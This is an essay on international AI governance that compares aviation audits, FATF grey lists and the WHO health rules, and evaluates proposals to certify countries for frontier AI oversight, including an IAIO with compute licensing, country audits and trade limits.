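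Efforts to set common standards can give a government a way to postpone its own decisions. Britain signed the Council of Europe's treaty in 2024 and now wants a G20 compact, but it still has no frontier AI law. If a family sued after an attack on their hospital, a court would find that neither effort obliged the government to do anything. A government that waits for common standards should at least say what it will do if none are agreed.

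Common standards have the least effect on a government that has weighed the risks and decided not to regulate, because it can decline to join them. The Trump administration has told the Security Council that it will not accept global governance of AI. China voted for the UN's role in November, but it has not joined the Nordic or the Paris call. Neither country currently loses much by staying out. Some researchers want to change that by certifying countries that meet common standards and restricting trade with the rest.

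## Audits and blacklists for states that neglect common rules

In aviation and finance, governments already restrict business with countries whose regulators neglect safety, and researchers who want to certify countries for AI have borrowed from both. In public health, governments agreed on minimum standards without a penalty for missing them, and most countries had not met them when Covid-19 arrived.

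### Airlines that pay for a careless regulator

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards for flying, and since 1999 it has audited whether governments enforce them. The auditors examine the national aviation authority, not the airlines. They ask up to 790 questions about a country's laws, inspectors, licences and handling of known faults. The country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. A country can raise its score only after ICAO has checked evidence that it fixed a problem.

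By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. It had never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen. The audited states oversee 99% of international air traffic (ICAO, 2025).

The countries that airlines want to fly to impose the penalties, since ICAO cannot ground aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sends its own inspectors to judge foreign regulators against ICAO's standards. FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* defines Category 1 countries as those that comply and Category 2 countries as those that do not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing US routes but cannot add new ones or sell seats jointly with American airlines.

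The United States gives failing ratings to friendly countries too. Israel spent about four years in Category 2, during which its airlines could not open new American services, according to International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel's aviation safety rating to Category 1*. Costa Rica had been in Category 1 since 1996 when it failed an assessment that began in October 2018, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. By April 2025 it was back in Category 1, while Bangladesh and six Eastern Caribbean states that share a regulator were in Category 2, as FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) shows. The EU can go further and ban every airline that a country licenses. It banned all of Indonesia's airlines in 2007 and lifted the last of the bans in 2018.

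The evidence that audits work is encouraging but mixed. Among the 159 countries that ICAO has audited under its current method, the average score rose from 62% to 69% in ten years. But when ICAO compared repeat audits, it found that scores had risen in 50 cases and fallen in 39. Fatal accidents have also become rarer since 1999 despite heavier traffic, but ICAO credits better technology as well as its audits, and nobody has separated their effects. The effect of a penalty is easier to see in a single country. Mexico lost its Category 1 rating in 2021 and amended its aviation law in 2023, partly to win the rating back. It regained the rating that September, as AviTrader (2023) reported.

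### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It has 40 recommendations for national laws and institutions. Teams of experts from other countries check whether a country has adopted the recommendations and whether they produce results, such as convictions and confiscated money.

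A country with serious gaps agrees to an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF puts it on a public "grey list". allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) describes how Côte d'Ivoire completed this process in two years. The FATF listed it in October 2024 and gave it a plan covering bank supervision, investigations and enforcement. In June 2026 the FATF judged the plan substantially complete and sent a team to check on site. It removed Côte d'Ivoire from the list on 30 October, along with Bulgaria, Monaco and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

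Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on a separate blacklist. The FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to apply extra checks to business with Myanmar.

The grey list carries no formal penalty. According to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), a listing does not by itself require American banks to apply extra checks to every customer connected with the country. Many foreign banks look harder anyway, which makes payments slower and more expensive. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. The true figure may be smaller, because listed countries often have other troubles that put investors off, though the paper tries to control for these. Leaving the list does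 not guarantee cheaper borrowing, according to allAfrica.

Reforms can also lapse. Iraq returned to the grey list in June 2026, eight years after the FATF stopped monitoring it, according to Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list*.

### Health rules that states checked for themselves

The International Health Regulations of 2005 bind 196 states and required each to be able to detect, assess and report outbreaks by June 2012. Each government judged for itself whether it had succeeded, and only 42 said they had. According to World Health Organization (WHO) slides that ICAO published, these were 23 of 55 states in Europe, 13 of 27 in the western Pacific, five of 35 in the Americas, one of 21 in the eastern Mediterranean, and none of the 47 in Africa or the 11 in south-east Asia.

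Another 118 states asked for two more years and got them. At the new deadline in 2014, 79 wanted a second extension and 51 had not told the WHO what they intended to do. To qualify, a government had to write to the WHO's director-general and explain the exceptional circumstances that had delayed it, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. By 2015, 64 countries had reported that they met the minimum, according to a WHO statement reposted under the title *Only 64 countries have met the minimum international health regulations*. That year the WHO's members extended the deadline to 2016 for every state that needed it, and governments that missed every deadline faced no penalty.

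China was among those that took an extension. In July 2014 it announced that it had met the standards, according to the National Health Commission's *China meets performance criteria for International Health Regulations* (2014). The standards include reporting emergencies promptly, but on 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website, not from a formal Chinese notification. China may well have had the laboratories and staff it claimed, but no outsider had tested whether local officials would quickly report bad news to their superiors.

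About two-thirds of states had failed to build the required capacities, according to *Failure of Core Capacities under the WHO International Health Regulations*, a legal article written during the pandemic. Outside inspections might not have saved them, because inspectors can find missing laboratories much more easily than they can identify ministers who will ignore laboratory reports. In 2021 an independent panel commissioned by the WHO found that countries' preparedness scores, including scores by outside experts, had not predicted how well they coped. The United States and Britain had ranked first and second in a prominent 2019 index.

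### Who bears the cost

All three regimes have a common standard, but aviation and finance add an outside check and an economic cost to the country. Both work through ordinary commercial pressure. A transport minister may not notice that the aviation authority is short of inspectors. But after a downgrade, the national airline cannot open its planned route to Miami, and its managers soon complain to the minister. The United States can apply this pressure without a treaty or court because it is only deciding who may use American airports. The cost ends when the country fixes the fault, which gives the minister a reason to act rather than just complain.

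Under the health rules, states that report outbreaks honestly sometimes suffer for it. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant and their government promptly told the WHO. Within days the United States, Britain and the EU had restricted travel from southern Africa. Such a response would discourage other governments from reporting honestly.

Inspectors could easily make the same mistake with AI. If they marked a country down for how many incidents its regulator recorded, regulators would stop looking for incidents. Inspectors should mark a country down for failing to find or report incidents, much as Australia's parliamentary committee wanted to stop regulators from using a company's own incident report against it.

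### A certificate for countries

In August 2023 Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed applying the aviation and finance model to AI. They come mostly from universities and research institutes, though two worked at Microsoft. They call the idea jurisdictional certification, because it certifies countries and not companies, and it has four parts:

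1. **A standard-setter.** States would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to write minimum standards with national regulators and companies. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, each country would license three things: models trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed customers.
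2. **An audit of countries.** The IAIO would check that a country had adopted the standards and could enforce them. The country's own regulator would inspect the companies. A country that could not afford such a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf.
3. **Trade limits.** Certified countries would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips.
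4. **A duty to enforce.** The IAIO could make those trade limits a condition of certification, so that a country that went on trading freely with an uncertified one would lose its own certificate.

The fourth part is an optional rule that gives members a reason to punish cheats. In an ordinary agreement, each member would rather leave this to others, because punishing a cheat means losing trade. Under this rule, a member loses more trade by going easy on a cheat than by punishing it. But Trager and colleagues admit that if a very large market left, others might follow until the rule collapsed.

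The scheme audits countries and leaves inspections of developers to national regulators, partly to protect trade secrets. If a developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, its home government would not want foreign inspectors to learn how. This arrangement makes the scheme easier for the United States or China to accept.

They think the trade limits would probably survive a legal challenge because trade treaties allow measures that protect life, health or national security. They are less certain about rules based on how a product was made rather than what it is, and an import rule about AI in the supply chain is largely of that kind. The question might never get a final answer, because the World Trade Organization has had no working appeals body since December 2019.

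Trager and colleagues thought that governments could agree on the structure within six months of a summit. They cited the 1944 Chicago conference, where 52 governments took little more than a month to agree on the treaty that founded ICAO. More than three years after the proposal, governments have not set up an IAIO. The comparison was optimistic from the start, because every country at Chicago wanted its airliners to land safely abroad, while AI developers and their governments are racing each other.

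### How a country might fail

Suppose a middle-income country has one AI developer, five large data centres and a licensing law that it copied from the IAIO's model text. The auditors bring 200 questions and get these results:

| Subject | Questions | Satisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 60 | 60 |
| Staff and records | 80 | 70 |
| Enforcement | 60 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 150 |

The country scores 75% on average, but its regulator has never refused a licence, and nobody there can say who rented 3,000 chips in one of the data centres last spring. An IAIO should fail the country on enforcement alone.

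If the IAIO then follows the FATF's practice, it publishes the country's name and agrees with its government on an 18-month plan to hire inspectors, identify the mystery customer and check the other four data centres. Foreign customers start asking the developer for extra paperwork. If the regulator completes the plan, a visiting team confirms it and the country comes off the list. If it doesn't, the country loses its certificate. Customers in Germany and Japan must then stop buying the developer's products, and the data centres can no longer replace their ageing chips. The owners of these businesses would put more pressure on the government than foreign diplomats could.

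A furniture factory in the same country used the local model to design a chair. Under a strict reading of the import rule, certified countries would have to refuse the chair, but customs officers cannot tell which software designed it. The factory could switch to a foreign model within weeks, but it might have to prove that it had. It would be simpler to apply the rule only to AI services and to products that contain a model, such as cars and medical devices.

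Revoking a country's certificate also comes too late to control a model that people have already downloaded, but it would change how the country supervises the next one.

### Rival designs since 2025

Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the FATF's risk group, argues in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (May 2026) that finance is a better model than nuclear arms control, because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. She concedes that the FATF is far from perfect. Under her proposal, panels of public and private experts would assess companies as well as states. They would judge results, because she expects technical procedures to be obsolete within months. Those that complied would gain market access, and the consequences of not complying would grow more severe over time. Her scheme is more flexible than Trager and colleagues'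 licences, but it gives industry a role in judging itself.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would monitor and inspect frontier AI directly. This would be a stronger check than reading a national regulator's files, but it would expose the secrets that Trager and colleagues wanted to protect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the IAEA works only with the consent of the states it inspects and cannot enforce anything alone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) borrows registries and certification from the FATF, but it calls for binding, verifiable rules because it aims to make it possible to pause the training of frontier models.

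*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes certifying companies and their products rather than countries. Accredited bodies would issue two certificates under one standard, one for how a company manages AI and one for the product itself, and other countries would recognise both. A careful company in a badly governed country could then still sell abroad, which is fairer to the company but would put no pressure on its government to improve. Macron's proposal to make the Paris Call a condition of sale has the same limitation, since it also applies to companies.

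*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries from S down to D, but a low grade carries no penalty. On AI agents, a country gets an S only if it has specific rules, limits on what agents may do, human oversight and records of agents' behaviour, and if its regulators have taken action. Policy arrangements for agents are enough for a B. The scorecard also covers whether a country has joined AI-related investigations or shared information with other countries since 2024. Investors could use such grades as banks use the FATF's lists, but so far nobody is required to.

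### Penalising the United States or China

Neither country nor the EU would pass an audit against the standards that Trager and colleagues sketched, because none of them requires a licence to train a frontier model. The IAIO would therefore have to begin with weaker standards or almost no members.

The FATF's record with powerful states is discouraging. In 2016 its evaluators found that the United States did not comply with the standard on identifying the real owners of companies. The FATF did not grey-list it. In 2021 Congress passed a law to fix the problem, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and will publish it in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted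 it, although Ukraine has asked it to. The lists do reach middle powers, since Turkey and South Africa have both been on the grey list in recent years.

Other countries have occasionally overruled an American regulator. In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the second crash of that aircraft type in five months, bringing the death toll to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU a day later, while the FAA still considered it safe and did not ground it until 13 March. Governments could similarly suspend an American AI model after a disaster. Airlines had other aircraft to fly, but governments would find it harder to suspend a model that their hospitals and ministries depended on. A suspension would also penalise one product, not the United States.

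Jurisdictional certification is therefore plausible only if the United States and China help to found it. Wagman similarly thinks an understanding between them is essential but not sufficient. Both would have a selfish reason to help, since they have spent heavily on AI and neither would want a reckless developer to move to a third country with cheap electricity and no rules. The trade limits could work well against such a country, because it would need American or Taiwanese chips and foreign customers.

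### Poorer countries and the price of failing

By November 2026 the FATF's grey list had 18 countries and territories. This count reflects the additions and removals recorded in Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) and New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026), and the four removals in October. Kuwait is rich, but the list also includes Haiti, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen, and it includes no G7 country. The FATF's president said that its assessors had rated 84% of the outcomes they examined in the world's least developed countries as having low effectiveness. The FATF has agreed to introduce assessments tailored to countries with little capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

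An AI scheme need not repeat this. A poor country with no developer and no large data centre has nothing to license, so its audit could be short. Limits on its exports would do little harm, since its companies mostly use models from elsewhere. Limits on its imports are more dangerous. If certified countries refused to supply AI services as well as chips, a clinic could lose its translation software because a ministry had not submitted a form. The scheme would be fairer if certified countries withheld only chips, and only in quantities large enough to train a frontier model.

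Companies may also withdraw from a listed country even when no rule requires it. The FATF has to keep telling banks not to cut off remittances and charities. An AI developer that earns almost nothing in a small country might likewise leave rather than do extra checks.

Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO monitor companies for governments that cannot do so themselves, which should cost each government less than building its own agency. But states that pool their oversight can still fail an audit. The Eastern Caribbean states had pooled their aviation oversight and were still in Category 2 in April 2025. The IAIO's service would also need funding, and governments have so far made no firm pledges to the UN's fund for AI capacity.

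### Laws that exist only on paper

In 2024 countries scored an average of 78% on aviation legislation in ICAO's audits, but only 57% on resolving the safety problems they had found. In western and central Africa the figures were 83% and 36%. Passing a law is much quicker than training inspectors and letting them ground airlines with political connections.

Trager and colleagues cite the FATF's finding that the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This figure mostly measures laws and institutions, and the FATF said in the same 2022 report that many countries still struggled to act effectively against financial crime. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

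An IAIO should therefore spend most of its time on enforcement. Its auditors could ask a regulator for the files on its last ten incidents and then ask the victims whether the files were accurate. They could run a drill in which a developer pretends that an agent has escaped, and time how long the warning takes to reach the ministry. They would need to repeat their audits often, because the 39 lower scores in ICAO's repeat audits show that a country can get worse after passing. They would also need to update their questions more often than ICAO, which used a set published in 2020 until the middle of 2025, because a list of questions about AI from 2020 would have predated ChatGPT.

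Trager and colleagues limit their scheme to civilian AI, so military work would go unexamined. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also leaves out defence and national security, partly because governments often do not publish their rules in these areas, and a reader cannot tell an unpublished rule from a missing one. Some companies supply the same models to armies and to the public, so a government could avoid scrutiny by calling the work military.

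### What an auditor of AI could see

Airlines are easier to audit than AI. An aircraft has a registration number and lands where officials can inspect it, and people notice when it crashes. An AI model can run in several countries at once, and it may do something dangerous without anyone noticing.

Banks helped make the FATF's standards enforceable, because most money passes through them and governments can order them to keep records. Trager and colleagues give data centres a similar role. The comparison works fairly well for companies that rent computing power, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a company using its own machines has no intermediary. This may matter less for frontier training, since a cluster large enough for it uses as much electricity as a town and is hard to hide. But smaller installations can still run or adapt a finished model, and inspectors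 would miss most of them.

Purely national schemes also leave a gap when models are used across borders. If a customer in Kenya uses a model that an American company runs in Ireland, no single regulator sees the whole exchange. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that cooperating governments could see such flows and recognise each other's certificates, while domestic regulators and the marketplace would control models in use.

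The scheme's greatest weakness comes from letting only the home regulator look inside a laboratory, a rule meant to attract the United States and China. The IAIO would have to trust what the regulator reports, and the scheme starts to resemble the health rules. Aviation partly solves this problem by letting ICAO's auditors read the national authority's inspection records and check whether it followed up on faults. IAIO auditors could do the same, with trade secrets blacked out. But the records would contain only what somebody had noticed. If the auditors had visited Washington in July 2026, they would have found no record of the Medicare breach, because OpenAI did not discover it until August. The evidence was in OpenAI's logs, which only an American regulator could have asked to see under this design.
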